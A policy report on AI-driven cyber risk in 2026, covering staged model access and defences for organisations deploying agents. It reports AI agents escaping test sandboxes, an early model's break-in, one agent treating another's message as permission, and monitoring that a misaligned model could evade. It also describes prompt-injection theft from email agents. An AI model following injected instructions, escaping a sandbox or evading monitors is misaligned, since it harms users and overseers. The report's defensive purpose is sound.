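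Price also matters to attackers. An attempt at one of AISI's simulated networks cost about $85 with Anthropic's Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. DeepSeek V4-Pro was also the weakest of these models, but an attacker who can try thousands of organisations needs only a few of them to be badly defended.

### Claude Mythos Preview from April to June 2026

IAPS's *Mythos and the Evolving Cyber Landscape* describes how Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026 and limited access to a few major technology companies through Project Glasswing. The partners, including Apple, CrowdStrike and the Linux Foundation, were to find and fix flaws in their own code before attackers had a comparable model. Anthropic offered up to $100 million in free use.

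Outside tests confirmed that the model was unusually capable. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* found a significant improvement in simulated attacks with many steps. Mythos Preview was the first model to complete AISI's simulation of an attack on a small, weakly defended company network. AISI estimates that the simulation would take a human expert about 20 hours.

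According to *The Next Mythos Moments* (Leicht and Phillips-Robins, 2026), companies with early access warned that the model could undermine the security of critical US infrastructure. In early June, the White House issued an executive order that set up a voluntary process for labs to share models with the government before release. On 9 June, Anthropic put Fable 5, its restricted model of the same class, on general sale and released Mythos 5 to vetted defenders.

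Three days later, Anthropic suspended both models under the government's export-control directive. Leicht and Phillips-Robins write that the government acted because of a vulnerability that Anthropic said was common to many openly available models. The government also stopped OpenAI from releasing its latest model to the public. Axios' *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate* (2026) reported that officials were still debating on 23 June how Anthropic should release its models. The government lifted the restrictions on both companies at the end of the month.

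The Glasswing partners had nine weeks with Mythos Preview before the public could use any model of its class. The government's intervention added about two and a half weeks in which the public had no access. It also took Mythos 5 away from the vetted defenders, so the extra time was less useful for defence than the first nine weeks.

### How large the jump was

An attacker has to find a flaw in a program and then write an exploit, code that takes advantage of the flaw. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) assessed the two skills separately and found clear evidence of a jump only in writing exploits.

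Epoch AI combined about fifteen tests, most of which measure exploit writing, into one index. On this index, Anthropic's Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a 90% confidence interval of 3 to 13 months. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead. Some sceptics had considered the two models equal, partly because testers had used an early version of Mythos Preview, weaker than the one Anthropic gave its partners.

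The evidence on finding flaws is harder to interpret. At 21 notable organisations, the number of serious vulnerabilities on public record was 142% above the 2025 level in April and 262% above it in May. But Project Glasswing also paid for much more searching, so older models might have found many of the same flaws with the same budget. In curl, heavily checked software that moves data over the internet, Mythos Preview found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms. Curl's maintainers had already used several AI scanners on it. Epoch AI concludes that Mythos Preview's main advantages in finding flaws are probably fewer false alarms and better judgement of which flaws are serious.

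These findings give a rough estimate of when attackers will have an open-weight model as good as Mythos Preview. If open-weight models stay six to seven months behind the labs, they will reach that level in October or early November 2026. If they instead keep improving at the pace they had before the jump, they will take about seven months longer, until May or early June 2027. AISI warns that its measured lag doesn't predict whether open-weight models will repeat the jumps of Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5.

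Staged access may itself push the date back. Developers can train a model on a stronger model's answers, a method called distillation, but only if they can get those answers. Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026) reports that researchers at the security company Graphistry suggested GLM-5.2 may be an illegal distillation of GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, which are both publicly available. Z.ai, which develops GLM-5.2, did not respond to a request for comment. If the researchers are right, limiting a model to a few vetted companies makes it harder to copy.

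### What defenders fixed, and where patching fell behind

Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, published some of the most detailed results. Anthropic's older Opus 4.6 model had led to fixes for 22 security bugs in Firefox 148. Firefox 150 fixed 271 vulnerabilities that Mozilla found with an early version of Mythos Preview, according to Mozilla's *The zero-days are numbered*. In all of April, Mozilla fixed 423 security bugs, about as many as in the previous 14 months combined (CryptoSlate's *Firefox finds 20 year old bug and patches 14 months of fixes*).

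*Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview* (2026) attributes Mozilla's success to both a better model and large improvements in how its engineers directed the models and filtered out useless results. Another company with the same model but without this experience should expect less success.

After someone finds a flaw, a developer has to write and test a fix, and every user has to install it. In *Beyond Glasswing*, Ee and Kraprayoon (2026) argue that AI has so far sped up finding flaws much more than fixing them. Rushing out updates is risky. In 2024, a faulty CrowdStrike update disrupted airports around the world. Hospitals and utilities also have to test updates against their own systems and find a time when they can interrupt service.

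A published fix helps attackers too, because they can compare the old code with the new and see what was wrong. This used to take rare expertise. Anthropic gave Mythos Preview 18 recent Firefox security fixes, and the model built working exploits for eight of them without human help. It also built eight complete attacks from 21 fixes to the core of Windows, whose source code is not public. Each attack gave an ordinary user full control of the computer.

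By late October, an open-weight model could do similar work. Epoch AI reported that GLM-5.3 had turned Firefox fixes into working exploits for six releases, at roughly $1,000 each. Mozilla had published these fixes in its code but not yet delivered them to users, so even people who install every update immediately would have been exposed. For this kind of attack, the buffer lasted less than seven months, though the result doesn't show that GLM-5.3 equals Mythos Preview in general.

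Mozilla normally keeps detailed bug reports private for several months after a fix, to protect people who update late. This protects them much less if a cheap model can work out the flaw from the fix. When a Glasswing partner repairs a flaw, users who update promptly become safer, but those who update late can be in more danger. The Record reports that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) has told organisations to prepare for a "patch wave", a rush of updates across all their systems. A hospital that takes three months to install an update will struggle with a patch wave whether or not it uses AI.

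### The attacks of autumn 2026

At the beginning of November, large technology companies were fixing hundreds of vulnerabilities in single updates, and the Linux kernel project had patched more than a thousand in October. Experts had not yet seen a matching rise in exploitation, according to *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* (Martin, 2026). But Richard Horne, who heads the NCSC, warned of an unprecedented rise in incidents within months.

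Three weeks later, on 24 November, the NCSC reported "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September. *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026) describes how they work. Attackers take software that security testers built to probe networks with AI agents, and combine it with cheap open models or closed models accessed through illegal resellers. The agents search more thoroughly than people, learn immediately from failed attempts and cost little to run. The resellers can shorten the buffer by giving attackers a closed model before any open-weight model catches up with it.

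The NCSC found no new kinds of weakness in these attacks, and said the tools gave typical attackers no capability they lacked before. An agent can now take minutes to find a forgotten password key or an unprotected connection between programs that might once have gone unnoticed for years. Attackers seem to have used AI mainly to find old mistakes faster, and much less to exploit the new flaws that AI had discovered, which helps to reconcile the two November statements.

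AI's role in the rise is fairly well established, since the NCSC names the tools, and organisations in several sectors have reported incidents. The size of the rise is unclear because Martin gives no count of attacks. Artex, the tool that gets the most attention, was reportedly used in an attack on the European Commission in October, and the FBI has warned that criminals and state-sponsored groups use it. Those reports don't show whether the attackers would have succeeded without it.

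The NCSC says that good security practice would prevent nearly everything it has seen, and that defenders can easily detect the current tools because they are noisy. This is more encouraging for organisations with a competent IT department than for those that have neglected the basics. NCSC's *Cyber chief* (2026) says years of "tech on the cheap" have left British organisations exposed.

The next buffer began on 3 September, when OpenAI started to release GPT-6 Astra. On 1 December, AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) described a simulated network with stronger security and no deliberately planted way in. The two OpenAI models broke into it in every completed run, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol never did. AISI had switched off the models' safeguards, so ordinary customers could not simply do the same. If the lag of six to seven months holds, attackers will have an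 open-weight model of similar ability between early March and early April 2027. Well-defended organisations would then have less reason to expect attackers to exploit only old mistakes.

### The case for and against staged access

Project Glasswing did produce fixes in its nine weeks. Leicht and Phillips-Robins think a lead of a few weeks may have been enough for defenders, because companies such as Mozilla and Palo Alto Networks control their own code and could repair it quickly. They expect the approach to work less well against biological threats, because defences such as vaccines and stockpiles take far longer to build.

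No one knows how many attacks the delay prevented. GPT-5.5 went on general sale in April with abilities close to those of the early Mythos Preview, and no cyber catastrophe followed. OpenAI's safeguards may have helped, or models at that level may have been less dangerous than people feared. The stronger version that Anthropic's partners received was a larger advance in ability, so the experience with GPT-5.5 is only partly reassuring.

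Staged access also favours the organisations that a lab selects. Ee and Kraprayoon, who support staged access, point out that the first Glasswing partners were mostly large US firms. By contrast, hospitals, utilities and port authorities have old systems and too few specialists. They got by partly because skilled human attackers were scarce and had better targets, but cheap AI attacks remove that protection. Early access to a model would do little for a hospital with nobody to run it. Such a hospital benefits mainly from fixes to the products it buys, and only once it installs them.

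Everyone outside the programme has to wait for the model's other benefits, and outsiders can't easily check a lab's claims about a model they aren't allowed to use. OpenAI has argued for wider distribution, with more access for defenders who qualify. This reaches more defenders but gives attackers more chances to pose as defenders.

*Beware delaying public deployment*, an essay by a member of the forecasting group AI Futures, raises a deeper objection to delaying release. A lab can use an unreleased model to build a more capable successor, so the decisions that determine whether humans keep control of AI may come before any public release. Delaying only the release leaves that danger in place and makes it harder for outsiders to notice. The essay recommends that labs delay release only if they also slow down development and their internal use of AI. The writer doubts that sharing a model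 with selected partners makes up for delaying its public release, and thinks Anthropic should have released Mythos soon after training it.

The same essay acknowledges that delay probably reduces misuse in the short term, but says the effect over one to five years is unclear, because a wider range of defenders can prepare if the public gets new capabilities gradually. These objections apply most strongly to long delays. A two-month pause for software companies to repair their products does little harm by comparison, provided the lab publishes what it learns. Each further month is harder to justify if the remaining problem is that hospitals haven't installed the repairs, because withholding the model doesn't make them do so.

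Competition also limits how long any lab can wait. Z.ai delayed the weights of GLM-5.3 by two weeks and gave selected security partners access in the meantime. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* contrasts this with OpenAI and Anthropic, which permanently require organisations to register before they can use the models most capable of hacking. A lab can withdraw a closed model, as Anthropic did in June, but it cannot recall downloaded weights. The buffer for a capability therefore ends when the least cautious developer able to match it publishes its model's weights.

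## Security measures that can be prepared ahead of adoption

The quickest protections need no research and no new product, so an organisation can put them in place within weeks. Protections built into AI products usually take months to reach customers. Standards that many companies have to agree on can take years, so work on them has to start long before most organisations feel a need for them.

### What one organisation can do within weeks

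An organisation can't restrict AI tools it doesn't know about, so it first needs a list of them. For each tool, the list should record who looks after it, what it can read and change, and whom it can contact. An IT department can start with invoices, web traffic and installed software, then ask staff, who will answer more honestly if nobody punishes them for past use. The list will still miss some home-made scripts, and it goes out of date whenever a vendor adds an agent to software the organisation already has.

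More than two thirds of the organisations in IBM's breach study had no process to limit unapproved AI tools. The share may be lower among organisations that have not had a breach, and IBM has a commercial interest in such findings because it sells security services.

The next step is least privilege, which means giving an agent only the access its task needs. An agent that books hospital appointments needs the calendar and patients' phone numbers, but not their medical notes. Each agent should also have its own account, because one that works through an employee's account can do whatever the employee can. In the simulation Lahav described, an agent found a password in a file it had permission to read, so IT staff also need to remove stored passwords from the files an agent can open.

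The Frontier Model Forum describes a stricter version, in which an agent gets a permission only when a task requires it and loses it as soon as the task ends. This suits one-off jobs but is awkward for an agent that updates a calendar from new emails every day, since someone would have to keep renewing the permission.

An isolated environment, or sandbox, limits which files and network connections an agent can reach. Software outside the model enforces these limits, so they hold even if an attacker manipulates the model, but they fail if someone overlooks an opening. OpenAI's test agents got out through a service for installing software, and Anthropic's through an internet connection that a configuration mistake had left open. Since two leading labs have made such mistakes, a bank should have someone try to break out of its sandbox before relying on it.

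Investigators need logs to work out what happened in an attack, although logs don't stop one. The harness, the software that connects the model to its tools, is a good place to record an agent's actions because they pass through it. Logging should start before the first incident, and the log should be stored where the agent can't edit it.

An agent should wait for a person's approval before it takes actions that nobody can undo, such as payments and deletions. Suppose an agent takes 300 actions a day, five of which are payments. A user has time to check the five payments, but will soon click without reading if asked to approve all 300. Even a careful user can approve a fraudulent payment if an attacker has planted a false bank account number in the agent's memory, so the user needs to compare the number with a record that the agent can't change.

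### Protecting an email agent

Attackers can use hidden instructions to steal data from a company mailbox only if the AI agent that manages it reads untrusted mail, sees private data and can send messages. Removing any one of these abilities prevents the theft, but each removal limits the agent in a different way.

| Ability removed | Why the theft fails | What the company loses | A milder limit |
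|---|---|---|---|
| Reading untrusted mail | The hidden instructions never reach the model | Help with enquiries from new customers | Read mail only from approved senders |
| Seeing private data | The agent has nothing worth stealing | Answers that depend on earlier emails or customer records | Open only one folder or one customer's file |
| Sending messages | The data can't leave the company | Automatic replies, since an employee has to send each draft | Send only to approved recipients |

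The milder limits, which the Frontier Model Forum also suggests in some form, keep the agent more useful but leave gaps. An attacker who takes over a supplier's mailbox becomes an approved sender. A rule that the agent may reply only to the person who wrote to it gives no protection against this attack, because the thief sent the message.

An agent that can open web pages can also leak data without using email. It can visit an address on the attacker's server with the stolen text added to the end, and the server records the full address. Some developers therefore stop agents from automatically opening addresses that are not already in a public index.

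Which ability to remove depends on the job. An agent that sorts newsletters doesn't need to send anything, and one that answers the public's questions about opening hours doesn't need private data. An insurer's claims agent needs all three abilities, so the insurer could split the work between two agents. The first would read strangers' letters and pass on only a claim number and a category from a fixed list. The second would open the policy file and write the reply without seeing the letter. A free-text summary from the first agent might carry hidden instructions from the letter to the second.

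This arrangement prevents the theft but loses detail. A letter explaining that the claimant has moved house and is recovering from surgery doesn't fit into a claim number and a category. The insurer would have to give such letters to a person or accept more risk.

### Responsibility in teams of agents

When several agents share a job, each may do its own part and leave any fault in the finished product for the others to fix. In *Aligning AI Teams*, Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026) tested ways to prevent this. In their main task, agents built a program to decide which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis. The program had to catch at least 95% of sepsis cases and keep the average cost per patient to $1,000 or less.

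These goals were designed to conflict, so the agents had to choose between safety and cost. Treating a patient cost $4,000 and discharging one cost $500, and 28 of the 100 test patients had sepsis. Catching 95% of the cases meant treating at least 27 people, which brought the average cost to at least $1,445 per patient.

Some runs used a single agent for the whole job, while others used a team in which a manager agent divided the job among eight coding agents that couldn't contact one another. With Claude Mythos Preview, the share of sepsis cases caught was 59 percentage points lower for the team than for the single agent. The gap was about 35 points for Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.6, and five points or less for two less capable models.

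More capable models did not always have larger gaps. In a second task, agents built a program to recommend popular news articles while avoiding misinformation. Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, 3 points, compared with 12 to 17 for the other models. A company therefore can't tell how safely a team of agents will work by testing one agent, or by testing the team on a different task.

Srinivasan and colleagues then changed how the team worked. One change made a coding agent the safety lead, responsible for the safety of the whole program and free to edit any file. Another had the manager write down the safety requirements before dividing the work. The table shows the average gain over the unchanged team in the sepsis task. The last column shows how much of that gain came from agents testing the finished program, noticing harm and trying to fix it.

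| Arrangement | Gain in sepsis cases caught | Share explained by testing, noticing and fixing |
|---|---|---|
| One agent working alone | 24.1 points | 84% |
| Team with a group chat | 12.5 points (not statistically significant) | 74% |
| Team with a safety document | 15.2 points | 6% |
| Team with a safety lead | 26.4 points | 76% |
| Team with both document and lead | 31.8 points | 62% |

The document seems to have made agents more cautious in their own parts of the work, and the lead made it more likely that someone checked the whole. Neither telling every agent that it was responsible for safety nor having agents review one another's work closed the gap. The researchers call this problem diffusion of responsibility. The evidence for this explanation is weaker in the news task, where testing, noticing and fixing consistently accounted for part of the gap with only one of the five models.

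The study used only Anthropic's models and involved no attacker. It directly supports giving one agent in a team responsibility for safety, which takes only a few lines of instructions. It did not test whether companies should also make a named person responsible for safety, but the missed warnings at OpenAI before the Hugging Face break-in suggest that companies should. That person should receive such warnings and have the authority to switch an agent off.

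### Protections built into products

A vendor can make many of these choices for its customers. For example, it could sell an email agent that only writes drafts until the customer allows it to send them. Some products already let users grant one-time access to sensitive information, or run an agent "logged out", without their passwords. As with Gmail's second sign-in check, many more people will probably use these options if the vendor turns them on by default. However, restrictions make an agent less impressive in its first week of use, which gives the vendor a reason to leave them off.

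Some vendors keep a directory of outside tools they have vetted. Customers can usually add other tools, and can test these in a sandbox before giving them real data. A directory protects customers only as long as the vendor keeps checking the tools in it, because an update can make a safe tool dangerous.

Vendors also train classifiers to detect hidden instructions. These reduce the number of successful attacks, but an attacker can keep trying. If a filter catches 99% of malicious emails and each attempt is independent, an attacker who sends 100 different emails has a 63% chance of getting at least one through (1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰). The Frontier Model Forum therefore advises against relying on detection alone.

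CaMeL, a design for AI agents, takes a different approach. It turns the user's request into a program in a restricted version of Python, then runs the program in an interpreter that keeps track of where each piece of data came from. Suppose a user asks the agent to forward the latest invoice from a printing firm to the accounts department:

1. The system writes a program from the user's request alone. The program finds the printer's latest email, takes the invoice and sends it to accounts.
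2. The interpreter runs the program and labels the invoice as data from an outside email.
3. The email also contains a hidden instruction to forward the company's merger plans. The instruction can't add a step, because the system wrote the program before it read the email.
4. Before sending the invoice, the interpreter checks a security rule, for example that the recipient's address must come from the user and not from an email.

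The rules are ordinary software, so their protection doesn't depend on the model recognising an attack. But someone has to write them, and a rule that is too loose will let data out. An attacker can still put false information in the data, for example by sending an invoice with the wrong amount. CaMeL is also poorly suited to requests such as "do what my manager's email asks", because the system can't write the program until it has read the email.

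CaMeL's protection makes an agent somewhat less useful. *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (Debenedetti et al., 2025), which introduced CaMeL, reports that a system using it completed 77% of the tasks in AgentDojo, a standard test of agents that face prompt injection. An undefended system completed 84%. Many companies would accept that reduction for an agent with access to payments, though perhaps not for one that drafts advertisements.

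*PACE* (2026) and *Environment Steering* (2026) propose related ways to control agents, based on where their data comes from or how it flows. The Frontier Model Forum still described CaMeL as novel in June 2026, so much of the work of building it into products and getting customers to use it probably remains to be done.

### Identity standards for agents

When an agent requests an account statement from a bank, the bank needs to know which agent it is, whom it works for and what that person has allowed. If the agent logs in with an employee's password, the bank can't tell the agent from the employee. A better method is to give the agent an access token, a digital pass with limited rights that can expire after a short time. Both sides have to support the same kind of token, so no company can solve the problem alone.

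Parts of these measures already exist. In September 2026, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST, 2026) finished its guidelines on protecting access tokens from theft and misuse. According to a NIST blog post, many weaknesses in how organisations identify agents have existed in identity systems for decades. Organisations can therefore prepare by applying existing standards properly, for instance by replacing shared passwords with separate accounts.

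Guidance specific to agents is at an earlier stage. In February 2026, Booth, Fisher and colleagues (2026), in *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*, proposed a NIST project on the subject. The proposal drew more than 600 formal responses, according to Identiverse's *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity*. NIST followed it in October with Booth (2026), *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems*. But in mid-November, the project's page, NCCoE's *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization*, was still asking for comments to help shape a draft project description. ("SI", for super intelligence, is the US government's new term for AI.)

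More than nine months had passed by then, which is as long as the whole preparation window assumed earlier for the average paying customer. Typical firms have perhaps 30 months, so they have a better chance of getting a standard in time.

The planned project also leaves out outside agents from untrusted sources and covers only agents inside organisations, according to the law firm Hogan Lovells' *Shaping the future of AI security*. Many deployers will have to deal with outside agents. An online shop, for example, may soon receive orders from strangers' agents and will need a way to tell whether a customer authorised a purchase.

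Other bodies are working on parts of the problem. The Coalition for Secure AI, an industry group, published version 1.0 of its guidance, *Agentic Identity and Access Management* (2026), in March. The OpenID Foundation (2026), which develops standards for signing in to websites and apps, warns that agents need detailed answers from an identity infrastructure that is still maturing.

The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which writes many of the internet's technical standards, discussed agents in two working groups and an exploratory session at its latest meeting. Flanagan (2026), in *What Exactly Are We Identifying When We Identify an AI Agent?*, asks what identifying an agent means for the person it acts for. A pass that lets a pharmacy recognise a patient's agent could also let other companies follow that patient from site to site. Designers therefore have to decide how much a pass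 should reveal, and that decision will be harder to change once many companies depend on it.

The US intelligence official Doug Cossa said in August that the government also had no unified way to establish AI agents' identity across agencies, according to PYMNTS's *US Intelligence Chief Calls for Digital IDs for AI Agents* (2026).

A good identity system would help against only some attacks. In the Hugging Face break-in, one agent took another agent's message as permission to continue. A system that checked authority could have shown that the sender was not authorised to give that permission. But an email agent that follows hidden instructions still has a genuine identity and valid permissions, so it also needs the other protections.

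### Patching capacity

How well an organisation copes with a "patch wave" depends on how many updates its staff can test and install compared with how many arrive. Suppose a hospital can handle 20 a month and normally receives 15. If 45 a month arrive for three months, its backlog grows by 25 a month and reaches 75. Once arrivals return to normal, it can clear only five extra updates a month, so catching up takes 15 months.

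If the same hospital could handle 25 updates a month, a quarter more, the backlog would reach 60 and take six months to clear, which is nine months less. The numbers are invented, but the example shows why even a short wave endangers an organisation that can only just keep up in normal times.

A hospital can free staff to concentrate on the record system by letting low-risk programs such as browsers update themselves. It can also remove unused software, agree in advance when each department can tolerate an interruption, and keep a copy of important systems for testing. None of this requires knowing which flaws AI will find. But budgeting for new staff and test systems may take a year, and attackers may have a new capability within seven months of the labs getting it.

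Some hospital equipment no longer gets updates from its manufacturer. The hospital then has to cut these machines off from the rest of its network or replace them, which can take years.

### Machine-checked proofs for common software

Software with fewer flaws needs fewer urgent updates. Developers often look for flaws by fuzzing, which means feeding a program huge numbers of unusual inputs to see whether it crashes. Fuzzing can't cover every possible input. Even an eight-byte input has about 18 billion billion possible values, and testing them all at a million per second would take more than half a million years. A mathematical proof can cover every input at once, but experts used to need years to write one for a real program.

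In October 2026, Anthropic and the verification company Theorem showed that AI can do much of the work of formal software verification. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) reports that Claude proved security properties of 123 open-source libraries (collections of code that other programs reuse). The libraries came from Google's OSS-Fuzz project, and the proofs run to 180 million lines, according to *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs* (Smith, 2026).

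The team expressed what each existing fuzz test checks for as a mathematical statement. Claude proved these statements, and the proof checker Rocq verified the proofs. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) reports that, for any input under 64 megabytes, the tested programs finish without a crash, a memory error or a failed internal check. The work took a few weeks, during which Claude also found and fixed bugs.

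The proofs cover 239 chosen ways of calling the libraries, not every function in them. They also assume a simplified computer with a RISC-V chip that runs one thread at a time. Most organisations use other chips, such as x86, which is harder to model. *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification* (Leip, 2026) reports a proof that covers a complete x86 program running on Linux, apparently the first of its kind. Similar results may therefore follow for the computers that hospitals and banks use, but so far the x86 results cover much less software than the RISC-V proofs.

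A proof is also useful only if it proves the right statement. *The proof is in the spec* (Tolmach and Klaus, 2026) points out that as AI makes proofs easier to produce, deciding what to prove becomes the difficult part. A proof that a payment program never crashes doesn't show that the program sends money to the right person. And better code doesn't stop a thief who tricks an employee into downloading a malicious file.

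Deployers can do little about formal verification themselves, apart from asking suppliers which verified libraries they use and installing the resulting updates. *How Could Formal Verification Help with Cyber Resilience?* recommends first verifying widely used programs of under 200,000 lines, with a definite plan for getting people to use the verified versions. It also recommends measures that work sooner and cover larger programs. This advice is sensible because a proof now takes weeks, but getting the verified code into a hospital's equipment may take years.

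### How labs' experience reaches deployers

Labs share what they learn mainly through system cards and incident reports. The delay can be short. The public could read about Mythos Preview's worst behaviour six weeks after Anthropic's staff began using the model. But a lab can report only what it notices. Anthropic did not discover the January break-in by an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 until August, so nobody outside the company could learn from it for seven months.

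*What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* proposes that labs regularly publish information about the models they use for important work inside the company. The proposal has four parts:

- **Capabilities:** how the models compare with public ones, and what share of the lab's internal computing they use.
- **Usage:** which tasks the models do, how long they work without human direction, and how much of their work on training systems an expert reviews.
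- **Safety measures:** how the lab monitors the models, and whether it has tried to defeat its own monitoring.
- **Governance:** who may use the models, which uses the lab forbids, and how it plans to respond to worrying behaviour.

The forbidden uses may be the most helpful part for deployers. If a lab doesn't let its own agents handle customer data unsupervised, a bank has good reason not to either, and the lab reveals few secrets by saying so. Details of monitoring are more sensitive because an attacker, or a misaligned model, could use them to avoid detection. The paper suggests publishing summaries and giving the details to regulators and trusted outside experts. Such experts can find real problems. For example, a METR researcher spent three weeks attacking some of Anthropic's internal monitoring and security systems and discovered several new weaknesses.

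Current law requires much less. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (Kwon and Casper, 2026) compares four sets of rules as they stood in January 2026.

| Rules | Coverage of a lab's own use | What the lab has to report |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act and code of practice | Probably covers systems that a lab puts into service for itself, with an exception for pure scientific research | Detailed reports for models on the market, but mainly a general safety framework for internal systems; serious incidents |
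| California's SB 53 | Covers internal use, but doesn't define key terms such as "extensively" | Confidential risk summaries every quarter; incidents within 15 days |
| New York's RAISE Act | Same as California | Confidential risk summaries every quarter; incidents within 72 hours |
| Proposed federal AI Risk Evaluation Act | Enforceable only once a lab releases a system | Code, data and model weights if regulators ask |

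Internal systems also change more often than labs report on them. A lab can give its agents new permissions the week after it sends a quarterly summary, and neither state's law defines which changes require an earlier update. Regulators have no independent way to check the summaries. They would first have to know which company to investigate before they could ask for more information under the federal proposal.

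The confidentiality of the state reports is the larger gap for a hospital or a bank. Regulators may learn about a problem inside a lab within days, but the organisations that will face it a year later hear nothing unless the lab chooses to publish. Legislators could have regulators publish a short, anonymous account of each type of incident and the control that would have stopped it, which would narrow this gap without exposing trade secrets.

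US agencies have begun to turn such experience into general advice. *Incident Response Practices for SI Agents* (gHale, 2026) reports that NIST and two security agencies published ten voluntary practices in October 2026 for handling incidents with highly capable agents. The practices are for organisations that train and evaluate such agents, mostly labs, but a deployer could also use them to plan for when its own agents work for long periods with little supervision.

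Lessons can also reach deployers through the products they use. Customers who use Claude Code's sandbox benefit from what Anthropic learned about approval fatigue, even if they have never heard of the problem.
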